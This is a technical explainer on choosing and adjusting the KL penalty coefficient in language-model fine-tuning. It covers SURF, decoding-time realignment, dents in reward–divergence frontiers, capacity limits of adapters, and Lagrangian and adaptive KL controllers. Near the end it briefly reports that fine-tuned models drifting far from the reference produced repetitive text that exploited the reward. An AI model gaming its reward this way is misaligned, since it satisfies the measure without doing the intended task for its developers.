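Their method treats the frontier as a road and w as a control that moves a point along it at a varying speed. Adding up the speed gives the distance travelled for each w, and inverting that relationship gives the weights for evenly spaced distances. Since the distances are unknown at first, SURF estimates them during training:

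1. Start with evenly spaced weights and train a model for a limited number of steps at each.
2. Measure the straight-line distances between neighbouring models on the graph of the two objectives, and add them up along the frontier.
3. Fit a smooth rising curve that relates w to the fraction of the total distance covered, and blend it with the previous estimate to reduce the effect of noise.
4. Read off new weights at equal distances, continue training each model from where it stopped, and repeat from step 2.

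Under certain regularity conditions, the error in the estimated curve shrinks by a constant factor per round, down to a floor proportional to 1/N², where N is the number of segments. One condition is that both objectives are strongly convex when written as quantities to minimise. Average reward is linear in the policy and so not strongly convex, which means the theorem does not directly cover a sweep of β, although a developer could still follow the same steps.

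Jiang and colleagues first tested SURF on small reinforcement learning problems. In one, an agent trades the value of a treasure against the time taken to reach it. The largest gap between neighbouring solutions was 17.2 times the smallest with evenly spaced weights, and 1.45 times with SURF. Averaging the parameters of the models at the two ends lowered this ratio to 1.04, but those solutions fell short of the frontier, so even spacing is only useful alongside a check that the solutions are good.

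In one test of SURF, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts, using one reward model for quality and another for factual faithfulness. With the same amount of training per model, SURF reduced the ratio of the largest gap to the smallest from 5.9 to 2.9. This ratio varied greatly between batches of 64 prompts, with a standard deviation of 5.4 for SURF. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30. These runs varied the balance between the two rewards and kept β fixed at 0.05, so they are only indirect evidence about spacing policies by β.

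Applying SURF to β would also require choosing a scale for the reward, because rescaling the reward changes distances on a graph of reward against divergence, and therefore which points count as evenly spaced. Spacing the policies by divergence alone avoids this problem. In the pass/fail example, divergences of 1, 2, 3 and 4 nats need β ≈ 0.250, 0.203, 0.173 and 0.140, and give pass rates of 36%, 58%, 77% and 93%. Most of the useful range lies in an interval of β only 0.11 wide.

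### Changing β without retraining

A developer who has already trained one model can estimate what others would be like. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from the fact that the ratio π_β(y)/π₀(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)/β). Raising this ratio to a power m gives a quantity proportional to exp(m · r(y)/β), which is the tilt for a coefficient of β/m. Therefore

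π_{β/m}(y) ∝ π₀(y) · [π_β(y)/π₀(y)]^m = π₀(y)^(1−m) · π_β(y)^m.

This is a geometric mixture of the reference policy and the tuned one. Setting m = 0 gives the reference, m = 1 gives the tuned policy, and m > 1 extrapolates to a smaller coefficient. The formula no longer contains the reward, so the developer doesn't need the reward model.

In the example with three responses, A, B and C are 0.82, 2.23 and 6.06 times as likely under the tilted policy at β = 1 as under the reference. Squaring these ratios, multiplying by the reference probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and rescaling to sum to 1 gives 0.426, 0.315 and 0.259, which are the tilted probabilities at β = 0.5.

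The mixture is exact only for whole responses, and rescaling it would require a sum over every possible response. Liu and colleagues' method, DeRa, instead mixes the two models one token at a time. Before each token, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every candidate and converts the scores to probabilities. DeRa adds m times the tuned model's logits to (1 − m) times the reference model's, converts the sums to probabilities, and samples the next token from them.

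A two-token case shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the reference policy begins with A or B with equal probability. After A, the second token brings a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability, and after B the reward is always 1.43. At β = 1, the tilted policy still begins with A about half the time, because the chance of a 2 offsets the risk of a 0. At β = 0.5, the higher reward counts for more, and the tilted policy begins with A about 61% of the time. DeRa mixes the first-token probabilities of the reference policy and the β = 1 policy, which are both about even, so it stays near 50% for every m.

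To find out how much this matters in practice, Liu and colleagues compared DeRa with models they retrained at each coefficient. In a simple test, a T5-small model received a higher reward for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens. DeRa and the retrained models had similar rewards and similar distributions of summary length.

A harder test used a T5-Large model trained at β = 0.1 to summarise Reddit posts. DeRa simulated coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01, and PaLM 2, a larger language model, judged the summaries of 1,000 posts. The win rates of DeRa and the retrained models agreed well, even with extrapolation, and both indicated that a coefficient below 0.1 would be better. A second measure was how often a model gave a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people preferred. On this measure, the gap between DeRa and retraining widened as m increased. Two models can also have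 similar win rates without having the same reward and divergence.

The researchers then applied DeRa to Zephyr-7b, a chat model trained at β = 0.1. The results suggested that a model trained at β = 0.2 would do almost as well on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10. A model retrained at 0.2 scored 7.23, against the original's 7.37, and kept more of the reference model's ability in mathematics. At large values of m, however, DeRa's output became incoherent. At m = 10, for instance, words ran together in a warning against making fake credit cards.

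Imperfect training adds another source of error. Any tuned policy π is the tilted policy for a reward, β · log(π/π₀), which may differ from the reward the developer specified. Geometric mixing over whole responses traces the frontier for this implied reward, and extrapolating with m > 1 magnifies any errors in it.

Running two models also doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Averaging the models' parameters instead of their logits avoids this overhead, but it performed worse in the Zephyr tests. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest using DeRa to find promising coefficients and retraining only at those values.

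## Where a weighted sum misses trade-offs

The guarantee that β can reach every worthwhile trade-off requires that, for any two available policies, some available policy does at least as well as a random choice between them. Developers often choose from a limited set, such as a few saved models or the policies that one small network can represent. Such a set may not meet this condition, and it can then contain good trade-offs that no β selects.

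### Three saved models

Suppose a developer has saved three versions of a model, or checkpoints, during fine-tuning:

| Checkpoint | KL (nats) | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 − 2β |
| End | 4.61 | 2.00 | 2.00 − 4.61β |

The middle checkpoint is Pareto-optimal among the three, because the start has less reward and the end has more divergence. The middle has a higher J than the start only if β is at most 0.395, and a higher J than the end only if β is at least 0.422. No β satisfies both, so the checkpoint with the highest J changes directly from the start to the end as β falls below 0.41.

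At 2 nats, the middle checkpoint's reward is only 0.03 below the straight line from the start to the end, which passes through 0.93. But if a point falls below that line by any amount, no β makes it maximize the weighted sum.

### Choosing a model at random

The developer can get a higher average reward and a lower divergence than the middle checkpoint without more training. Before each response, a program picks the end checkpoint with 43% probability and the start checkpoint otherwise. The average reward is 0.57 × 0.11 + 0.43 × 2.00 = 0.92, and the divergence is at most 0.43 × 4.61 = 1.98 nats.

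The true divergence is usually lower than this limit. The reference policy and the "always C" policy from the earlier three-response example have the same rewards and divergences as the start and end checkpoints. If they are the two checkpoints, the true divergence is 1.33 nats. Picking the end checkpoint 58% of the time then raises the divergence to about 2 nats and the reward to 1.21.

The program has to choose between the start and end checkpoints again for every response. If it chose only once, users would always get the same checkpoint and never the trade-off in between. The developer also has to store and run two models. A single network that produced the same distribution of responses would make the second model unnecessary, but a small network may be unable to do so.

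### What one network must do to copy a mixture

Suppose a response consists of three tokens, each either A or B, and only BBB passes a check. The reference policy generates B at each position with probability 0.1, so it passes 0.1% of the time. Now consider a family of policies that can change the probability of B at each position but cannot take earlier tokens into account. For any given divergence, the policy with the highest pass rate uses the same probability p at all three positions, so it passes with probability p³.

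The last column of this table gives the pass rate from choosing at random between the reference policy and a policy that always writes BBB. This random choice has no more divergence than the simple policy in the same row.

| p | Pass rate | KL (nats) | Pass rate from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 2.7% | 0.46 | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 1.53 | 22% |
| 0.7 | 34% | 3.10 | 45% |
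| 0.9 | 73% | 5.27 | 76% |
| 1 | 100% | 6.91 | 100% |

All six simple policies are Pareto-optimal within their family, but the frontier has a deep dent. As β falls past about 0.145, the best simple policy jumps from p = 0.107 to p = 0.99, which raises the pass rate from 0.12% to 97%, and no β selects a policy in between. If every distribution were available, β = 0.145 would select one with a pass rate of about 50%.

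The random choice with a 22% pass rate is not in the family because its tokens depend on one another. Its first token is B 30% of the time. When the first token is B, the program is more likely to have picked the policy that always writes BBB, so the probability that the second token is also B rises to 77%. After two Bs, the probability of a third is 97%. After an A, the probability that the next token is B is only 10%.

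The same holds for any two language models. The mixture's probability for the next token is a weighted average of the two models' probabilities, and the weight on each model is the probability that it generated the text so far. A single network that copies the mixture must therefore predict what both models would generate next and keep track of which one the text resembles. A large network may learn to do this, but a small one may lack the capacity.

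### The case that weighted sums are enough

Reinforcement learning researchers have long disagreed about whether weighted sums can find every good trade-off between several rewards. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the set of achievable outcomes is convex under standard conditions. Many researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set was not convex.

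The theorem concerns an agent that moves between a finite number of states and chooses from a finite number of actions. Each action earns one reward per objective, and later rewards count for less. The agent's policy is stochastic and stationary, meaning that it may choose actions at random but must use the same probabilities whenever it is in the same state.

One of the two proofs in the paper works by counting actions:

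1. For each policy, work out how often the agent takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. These frequencies make up the policy's occupancy measure.
2. Each objective is a sum of the frequencies multiplied by fixed rewards, so it is linear in the occupancy measure.
3. Average the occupancy measures of two policies. By a theorem that Kallenberg proved in 1983, the result is the occupancy measure of another stationary policy. Dividing the frequency of each action by the total for its state gives that policy's probabilities.
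4. The outcomes of any two policies can therefore be averaged, so the set of outcomes is convex, and every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum.

For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. Step 3 is the calculation that turned the random choice in the three-token example into probabilities of 30%, 77% and 97%.

The set of outcomes also has flat sides. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) state that the occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. They add that the whole polytope is generated by the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. For agents judged on their long-run average cost, Luo and Pappas (2026) show in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* that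 policies at neighbouring corners differ in only one state. An agent reaches the edge between them by choosing at random between the two policies' actions in that state.

The probabilities must account for how often each policy visits the state. If the first policy visits it three times as often as the second, the agent reaches the midpoint of the edge by taking the first policy's action in that state 75% of the time.

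### Why algorithms still miss points

If the theorem is right, experiments with weighted sums must miss trade-offs for some other reason. Lu, Herman and Yu give two: most algorithms favour deterministic policies, and flat faces make the result extremely sensitive to the weights.

A deterministic policy can reach the corners of the set but usually not the faces between them. Choosing from a fixed list of checkpoints has the same problem. Q-learning, which learns the value of each action and then takes the best one, normally produces deterministic policies. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), Q-learning with 11 sets of weights missed solutions where the frontier curved inward. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of non-dominated options instead of a single score, found most of them.

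A small example from Lu, Herman and Yu shows how the best policy changes with the weights. It has two states, two actions and two objectives. Starting from the first state, the three Pareto-optimal deterministic policies have outcomes of (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2). If the first objective has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the weighted sum is highest at (4, 8.5) when w is below 1/6, at (6.5, 8) when w is between 1/6 and 1/2, and at (12.5, 2) when w is above 1/2.

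A stochastic policy can achieve a balanced outcome such as (9.5, 5), but it maximises the weighted sum only when w is exactly 1/2, where it ties with every other point on the edge. Changing w from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the result from one end of the edge to the other.

### Curving the flat faces

To remove ties along a flat face, Lu, Herman and Yu add a strongly concave function of the action probabilities to every reward. This function curves downward everywhere by at least some fixed amount, so an even mixture of two different policies always scores higher than the average of their scores. They prove that each set of positive weights then gives a single outcome, that the outcome changes continuously with the weights, and that varying the weights covers the whole new frontier.

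The added term is entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. With an entropy term of strength 0.5 in the two-state example, changing w from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the outcome only from (9.2, 5.2) to (9.7, 4.8). The term lowers the sum of the two objectives only slightly, from 14.5 on the original edge to about 14.46 at w = 0.49.

They tested the resulting algorithm, CAPQL, on four simulated robots with objectives such as moving forward and saving energy. It achieved higher average returns than earlier algorithms based on weighted sums, and its results varied less between runs than those of the closest competitor. In tests on one robot, making the entropy term too strong reduced performance. The weights stayed within 22.5 degrees of equal weighting, so the experiments provide little evidence about the ends of the frontier.

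A KL penalty has the same effect as an entropy bonus. Entropy equals a constant minus the KL divergence from a policy that chooses all actions equally often, so an entropy bonus is a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. When a developer combines two rewards at a fixed β, each weighting gives one tilted policy, and small changes in the weights produce small changes in the policy.

The KL penalty's smoothing effect weakens as β shrinks. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often. The first earns 1 point on the first reward and 0 on the second, and the other earns the reverse. The rewards have weights w and 1 − w. At β = 0.05, changing w from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the probability of the first response from 40% to 60%. At β = 0.001, the same change raises it from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, and without a penalty it rises from exactly 0% to exactly 100%.

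But a KL penalty cannot remove a dent in the frontier caused by restricting the set of policies. The three-token example includes a full KL penalty, and its frontier still has a deep dent.

### The case against fixed weights

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that fixed weights "provably" fail to capture the non-convex parts of a frontier. They argue that the problem is especially serious for language models, because a network's objectives depend on its parameters in a highly non-linear and non-convex way. They therefore propose two methods for changing the weights during training.

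If the user has already chosen weights, the training program tests each new checkpoint to see whether it extends the best set of trade-offs found so far. The measure is hypervolume, the volume of the region of outcomes that the set matches or beats. The program then multiplies the next rewards by

0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(increase in hypervolume),

which is 0.5 when there is no increase and approaches 2 for a large one. This factor applies to the whole weighted reward, so it doesn't change the balance between objectives.

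If the user has no preference, the program adjusts the weight on each objective. It computes each objective's gradient, the direction in parameter space that improves that objective fastest. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large or points the same way as the others, since training on it then produces more improvement overall.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clear reasoning. They compared their methods with three fixed weightings. With the training algorithm GRPO, the results for the gradient-based method were as follows, averaged over the best trade-offs from each setup:

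| Weighting | Accuracy | Length (tokens) | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, favouring accuracy | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, balanced | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, favouring efficiency | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Gradient-based | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |

The gradient-based method also beat all three fixed weightings on every measure with REINFORCE, an older training algorithm. With another algorithm, RLOO, it produced shorter and clearer answers but was less accurate than the weighting that favoured efficiency (0.820 against 0.830). On average, the method needed 6.1 fewer training steps to reach its best trade-offs. The hypervolume method gave more mixed results.

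These improvements don't show that fixed weights miss part of the frontier. If the gradient-based policy beats the policy from a balanced run on every reward, it also has a higher weighted sum, so the balanced run failed to maximise its own objective. This suggests that the gradient-based method optimised better. The comparison also covers only three fixed weightings, and another might do as well. The gradient-based runs had no KL penalty, so they provide no evidence about the frontier of reward against KL divergence.

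Conflict between gradients can make weighted sums hard to optimise even where they have the right maximum. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) criticises weighted sums for this reason. Its method, PRISM, trains a separate policy for each reward, plus one that learns to produce failures, and combines the policies' scores for each token. On science questions, PRISM beat the strongest alternative by 0.6 to 17.8 points, depending on the model.

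Unlike choosing a policy at random, this kind of mixing favours responses that have high probability under all of the policies, as the geometric mixing in DeRa does. The method's derivation also starts from a weighted sum of rewards with a KL penalty, so it is a new way to maximise that objective rather than to reach points that weighted sums exclude.

### Policy space and parameter space

A network's parameters determine its policy, and the policy determines its average reward and divergence. The proof by Lu, Herman and Yu is about the set of all policies, while the argument by Lu, Wang and colleagues is about non-convex mappings from parameters to reward and divergence.

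A complicated mapping from parameters to outcomes does not by itself create a dent in the frontier, because the frontier depends only on which outcomes the parameters can produce. In the three-token example, one program might store the probability p directly and another might store its logarithm. Their mappings differ, but both programs can produce the same policies, so they have the same frontier.

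The convexity proof applies to any network that can represent every policy, however complicated the mapping from parameters to policies is. Each Pareto-optimal policy then maximises some weighted sum, although training may fail to find it. If the network can represent only some policies, the proof no longer applies. The frontier may then curve inward in places, and a weighted sum would miss the trade-offs there even with perfect training.

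The three-token example has both problems. Below β ≈ 0.145, the best simple policy passes at least 97% of the time. But because J falls before it rises again, gradient-based training that starts from the reference policy and takes small steps would stay at a pass rate below 0.5% unless β is below about 0.047. A developer who saw only the trained models would therefore misjudge where the jump is, and could not tell from the jump alone whether the network or the training caused it.

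*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a related method of balancing several rewards. The method's classical guarantee assumes a convex target and exact best responses, but developers train non-convex networks with approximate value estimates. Extending such guarantees to real training is still an open problem.

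### Networks too small for all their tasks

In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly when limited capacity keeps weighted sums from reaching some trade-offs in a two-layer linear network. The network predicts several numbers from the same input, one for each task. All tasks share the first layer, which has q units, and each task has its own output weights. With k tasks, the network can make the best linear prediction for every task at once if q is at least k. If q is smaller, the tasks compete for the shared units.

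With a single shared unit, the set of achievable results consists of 2^(k−1) curved surfaces. Where these surfaces meet, they can form a valley containing a Pareto-optimal point. A weighted sum cannot select that point, because moving away from it along one of the surfaces always raises the sum.

Three tasks are enough to produce such a valley, for example when their best predictions are equally variable and each pair has a correlation of −0.3. Each task's score is the share of the variation in its best prediction that the network captures. With one shared unit, the best balanced solution scores 35% on every task, but the network can also score 65% on any two tasks and 0% on the third.

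The three lopsided solutions average 43% on every task, so for any choice of weights, at least one of them must have a higher weighted sum than the balanced solution, even though the balanced solution is Pareto-optimal.

Hu and colleagues proved that, with one shared unit, weighted sums reach the whole frontier if flipping the signs of some tasks' best predictions can leave no pair with a negative correlation. Flipping a sign is harmless because the task's output weight can flip it back. In the example, flipping one sign makes two of the correlations positive but leaves the third negative, and no other combination of flips works. A similar condition applies to a network with k − 1 shared units.

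The converse is that weighted sums miss part of the frontier whenever the condition fails. This result relies on two technical assumptions about the shape of the frontier, although the researchers do not need them when there are three tasks. If the best predictions are independent random draws from a symmetric distribution, the probability that the condition holds shrinks roughly exponentially with the square of the number of tasks.

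A test of the theory used networks with one shared unit to predict three torques in SARCOS, a robotics dataset for which the condition fails. Across 100,000 random sets of task weights, the solutions clustered near the corners and edges of the frontier, where they did well on one or two tasks, and left a large gap in the middle. MGDA and MGDA-UB, which look for a direction that improves all tasks at once, found balanced solutions in the gap.

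Choosing between two trained networks at random for each input makes the frontier convex again. This is the same solution as choosing between checkpoints.

The result applies only indirectly to β. With two tasks, flipping one sign is always enough to remove a negative correlation, so this kind of network never produces a dent. Reward and KL divergence are also two objectives, but they are not squared prediction errors, and the three-token example shows that they can produce a dent. The proofs cover only linear networks with one or k − 1 shared units. Hu and colleagues leave non-linear networks as an open problem and acknowledge experiments in which well-tuned weighted sums did as well as more specialised methods.

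### Adapters and steering vectors

Large language models have far more capacity than these small networks, but developers often fine-tune only a small part of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and adds a trainable update to some of the model's weight matrices. Each update is the product of two narrow matrices, whose width, called the rank, limits the changes it can make.

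In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) use a form of LoRA to train one model that covers many trade-offs between rewards. They prove that weighted sums recover the entire frontier if the model can represent every distribution over responses and training finds the maximum for each set of weights. They call these assumptions easy to satisfy and report convex frontiers in their experiments. But the first assumption excludes the limited capacity that could cause a dent in the frontier, so the theorem does not rule out a dent with real adapters.

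Experiments that vary the rank suggest that small adapters are often enough to earn reward. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model scored 79.3% on hard mathematics problems, compared with 73.1% at rank 64 and 4.7% at rank 128. Larger adapters can represent everything that smaller ones can, so the drop must come from training, not a lack of capacity. In *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026), a smaller model's average reward stayed between 0.824 and 0.844 as the rank varied from 8 to 128.

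Neither experiment measured how much reward the adapters could earn at each level of KL divergence. An adapter might reach a high reward but be unable to represent the best policies at intermediate levels of divergence. The simple policies in the three-token example have this limitation, even though they can pass 100% of the time.

*How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (2026) addresses capacity more directly. It derives limits on how closely an adapter of a given rank can reproduce the changes that a larger one makes to a model's attention, the mechanism that decides which earlier tokens influence the next. It measures closeness by a KL divergence on attention inside the model, and stresses that its results do not bound the error in the model's output.

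Steering vectors are more restrictive. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave the model frozen and add a vector to its internal state just before it computes the scores for the next token. The vector can vary by position in the response but does not depend on the preceding tokens. The researchers point out that such vectors generally cannot produce the tilted policy.

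The simple policies in the three-token example are a special case of this method. In that example, the reference policy ignores earlier tokens, and a vector at each position can change only the probability of B at that position. Steering vectors can therefore produce a frontier with a dent, at least in a toy model. Entesari and colleagues tested their method on four language models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, but they did not look for dents.

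No published experiment appears to have shown an unsupported point on the reward–KL frontier of a large language model, but most measurements could not have revealed one. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), for instance, plots reward against KL divergence for models trained with different penalty coefficients. Each model was trained to maximise a weighted sum, so a gap between the results might be a dent in the frontier or a part of it that untested coefficients would have reached.

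To find an unsupported point, a researcher would have to train the same network with a method that can target trade-offs inside the gap, and get a policy that lies below the line between two policies from the sweep. They would then have to show that no other setting of the network's parameters does better on both measures. This is feasible for a model with three tokens, but nobody knows how to do it for a network with billions of parameters.

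## Setting a divergence budget and letting a multiplier find the coefficient

A developer who wants the highest reward available within 2 nats of the reference policy can set that limit directly, without searching for the β that produces it. This is called the epsilon-constraint method, which optimizes one objective while limiting the other. Here the limit on KL divergence, ε, is the divergence budget. With a suitable ε, the method can select any Pareto-optimal policy, even one in a dent in the Pareto front. But training programs usually enforce the budget by adjusting a multiplier on the divergence, and at a dent this multiplier fails in the same way as a fixed β.

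### Limits instead of weights

The method has two forms:

- maximise E[r] subject to KL ≤ ε;
- minimise KL subject to E[r] ≥ R, where R is a reward threshold.

The developer can select a particular Pareto-optimal policy by setting the budget to that policy's divergence. No other policy within the budget can have a higher reward, because then the chosen policy would not be Pareto-optimal. This holds whatever the shape of the frontier, even for policies in a dent.

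A budget of 2 nats rules out the end checkpoint, whose divergence is 4.61 nats. Of the other two saved checkpoints, the middle one has the higher reward (0.90 against 0.11), so the budget selects it, although no value of β does. If several policies tie for the highest reward within the budget, the developer should take the one with the least divergence, since the others are not Pareto-optimal.

### When a budget and a penalty agree

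Checking a list of saved models against a limit is easy, but gradient-based training needs a single number to increase. The standard choice is the Lagrangian, which charges for divergence over the budget and gives credit for divergence under it:

L(π, β) = E[r] − β · (KL − ε).

The coefficient β is a Lagrange multiplier. For any fixed β, the term βε is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises L also maximises J.

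The dual function, D(β), is the highest value of L at a given β. The β term does not lower L for a policy within the budget, so L is at least that policy's reward. D(β) is therefore never below the best reward available within the budget. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of D and that best reward. If the gap is zero, strong duality holds, and the best policy within the budget also maximises J at the β where D is lowest.

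Strong duality holds if the problem is convex and some policy is strictly feasible, meaning that it satisfies the limit with strict inequality. The problem is convex when the policy can be any distribution over responses. The reference policy has a divergence of zero, so it is strictly feasible for every positive budget. For a reward threshold R, some policy must have an average reward above R.

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, a budget of 2 nats gives β ≈ 0.37 and an average reward of 1.29. The multiplier β is the reward gained per extra nat, so raising the budget to 2.1 nats adds about 0.037 to the average reward. If the developer instead sets a reward threshold of 1.29, the policy is the same, but the multiplier is now the extra divergence needed per unit of reward, λ = 1/β ≈ 2.7.

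A budget also reaches the two ends of the frontier, which a sweep of positive β only approaches. A budget of zero selects the reference policy, and a budget of 4.605 nats selects the policy that always gives C. When every distribution is available, budgets and penalties select the same policies between those ends.

### A multiplier at a dent

The three checkpoints violate the convexity condition. With ε = 2, their values of L near the critical price are:

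| Checkpoint | L | β = 0.40 | β = 0.41 | β = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.11 + 2β | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| End | 2.00 − 2.61β | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The middle checkpoint never has the highest value. D has a minimum of 0.93 at β ≈ 0.41, while the best reward within the budget is 0.90, so the duality gap is 0.03. The middle checkpoint also lies 0.03 below the straight line between the other two.

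Suppose a program raises β by 0.01 for each nat over the budget, lowers it by 0.01 for each nat under, and then picks the checkpoint with the highest L. Starting from β = 0.5, it picks the start checkpoint, which is 2 nats under the budget, until β has fallen to 0.40. It then picks the end checkpoint, and β rises to 0.426. From then on, the program keeps switching between the start and end checkpoints, and β stays between 0.39 and 0.44.

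The program picks the end checkpoint about 43% of the time, so the average divergence is 2 nats and the average reward is 0.93, the same as for a random choice between the two models. But the developer releases only the model the program picked last, which either uses none of the budget or exceeds it by 2.61 nats.

The duality gap can be much larger than 0.03. In the three-token example, where the simple policies pass a check with probability p³, the best simple policy within 1.53 nats passes 12.5% of the time. The lowest value of D is about 22%, so the gap is roughly 0.1.

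### Penalties that work in a dent

The multiplier fails because the Lagrangian is linear in divergence. An augmented Lagrangian adds curvature by subtracting (ρ/2) · (KL − ε)², where ρ is a positive number. For an upper limit, the full formula holds the total adjustment constant once a policy is far enough under the budget. At β = 0.4 and ρ = 0.1, the three checkpoints score 0.71, 0.90 and 0.62, so the middle one has the highest score. On the graph of reward against divergence, points with equal scores now form an upward-bending curve instead of a straight line, and the curve can touch a point in a dent.

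The extra term also changes gradient-based training. It makes the effective KL coefficient β + ρ(KL − ε), which adjusts immediately when the policy goes over or under the budget. Among the simple three-token policies, the one with p = 0.5 uses exactly 1.53 nats. At β ≈ 0.114, the ordinary Lagrangian has zero gradient there, but the point is a local minimum, so training moves away from it. With ρ = 0.05, the same point becomes a maximum.

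*Every Sample Counts* (2026) fine-tunes language models under constraints on individual examples. It notes that optimization theorists proposed augmented Lagrangians to close duality gaps in non-convex problems. In its experiments, the augmented version outperformed the ordinary Lagrangian.

An exact penalty charges only for divergence over the budget:

E[r] − w · max(0, KL − ε).

The middle checkpoint scores 0.90 for every weight w, and the end checkpoint scores less than 0.90 when w exceeds 0.42. Any weight above 0.42 works, so the program doesn't have to adjust w during training.

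*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of penalty to limit harmful responses. The best policy that meets the limit incurs no penalty, so a policy that breaks the limit can be optimal only if its extra reward is at least as large as its penalty. The violation is therefore at most the range of possible rewards divided by w. The paper states that a weight of R_max/δ keeps the violation below δ, where R_max bounds the size of the reward. This follows if rewards run from 0 to R_max, but if they can also be negative, the range and the required weight are up to twice as large. In practice, the researchers used a moderate fixed weight without calculating R_max.

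A log barrier adds τ · log(ε − KL) to the reward. This term falls toward minus infinity as the divergence approaches the budget ε, so the policy has to stay strictly below it. With a budget of 2.1 nats, the middle checkpoint scores highest for any τ below about 0.26. A smaller τ lets the policy move closer to the limit, but *L3Ms* (2024) warns that training with a very small τ from the start is unstable. Its method trains at one value of τ, then repeatedly lowers τ and continues training from the resulting model.

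With these methods, a policy in a dent can have the highest score, but training may not find it because the score may still have other local peaks.

### The adaptive KL controller

The first widely used method for hitting a divergence target was simpler. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the models hard to compare. For some experiments, they therefore chose a target and let a controller adjust β:

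e = (KL − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + K · e), with K = 0.1.

If the target is 6 nats and the policy's divergence is 6.6, the error e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 9 nats, the error would be 0.5, but clipping reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by only 2%. Clipping keeps one noisy batch from changing β much. It also makes the controller slow to correct a bad starting value, since doubling β takes at least 35 updates. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) used the same rule with K = 0.2, which roughly halves this delay.

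Ziegler and colleagues set KL targets of 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for positive text. For summarisation, they fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that the controller treats β as a Lagrange multiplier, raising it when the divergence is over the target and lowering it when the divergence is under. Because the controller changes β by a percentage, β can become very small but never reaches zero. Where the trade-off curve has a dent, the controller has the same weakness as any other plain multiplier.

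The controller can also fail to keep divergence low. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), a PPO run used adaptive control with an initial β of 0.05. The policy moved so far from the original model that the KL term dominated the reward, and the reward began to fall midway through training. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control and still discarded every run that finished with a divergence above 20, because large divergences tended to accompany repetitive text that exploited the reward.

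*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) rewards one model for favouring the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely in another. The scale of this reward varies between pairs of models, so no single coefficient suits them all. The paper's controller adjusts the coefficient according to whether the average reward is positive or negative, rather than aiming for a target divergence.

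Lambert traces adaptive control to an early version of PPO that doubled or halved β to keep the divergence near a target. Later work on constrained reinforcement learning used PID controllers, which respond to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The response to the current error has the same effect as the extra term in an augmented Lagrangian. TRL, a popular training library, has since deleted its adaptive controller, and another library, open-instruct, uses a fixed β of 0.05. Developers training agents now pay more attention to a different limit, which is how far the policy can drift from the copy that generated its training responses.

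### Dual descent and the one-shot method

The controller changes β while the policy is still learning. Dual descent separates the two steps:

1. Train the policy to maximise J at the current β.
2. Measure its divergence and replace β with max(0, β + η · (KL − ε)), where η is a step size.
3. Repeat until the divergence matches the budget.

The name comes from the dual function D, whose slope at β is ε minus the divergence of the best policy, so each update moves β downhill on D. In the example with responses A, B and C, with a budget of 2 nats and η = 0.1, the updates move β from 1 to 0.81, 0.63, 0.48, 0.38 and 0.37, where it settles. The drawback is that every new value of β requires more training.

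When the policy can be any distribution, the developer can find β before training. The maximum of J is β log Z, so

D(β) = β · log Z + β · ε,

with log Z averaged over prompts. This is a convex function of one number. A developer can estimate it by sampling responses from the reference policy and scoring them, find the β that minimises it, and train once.

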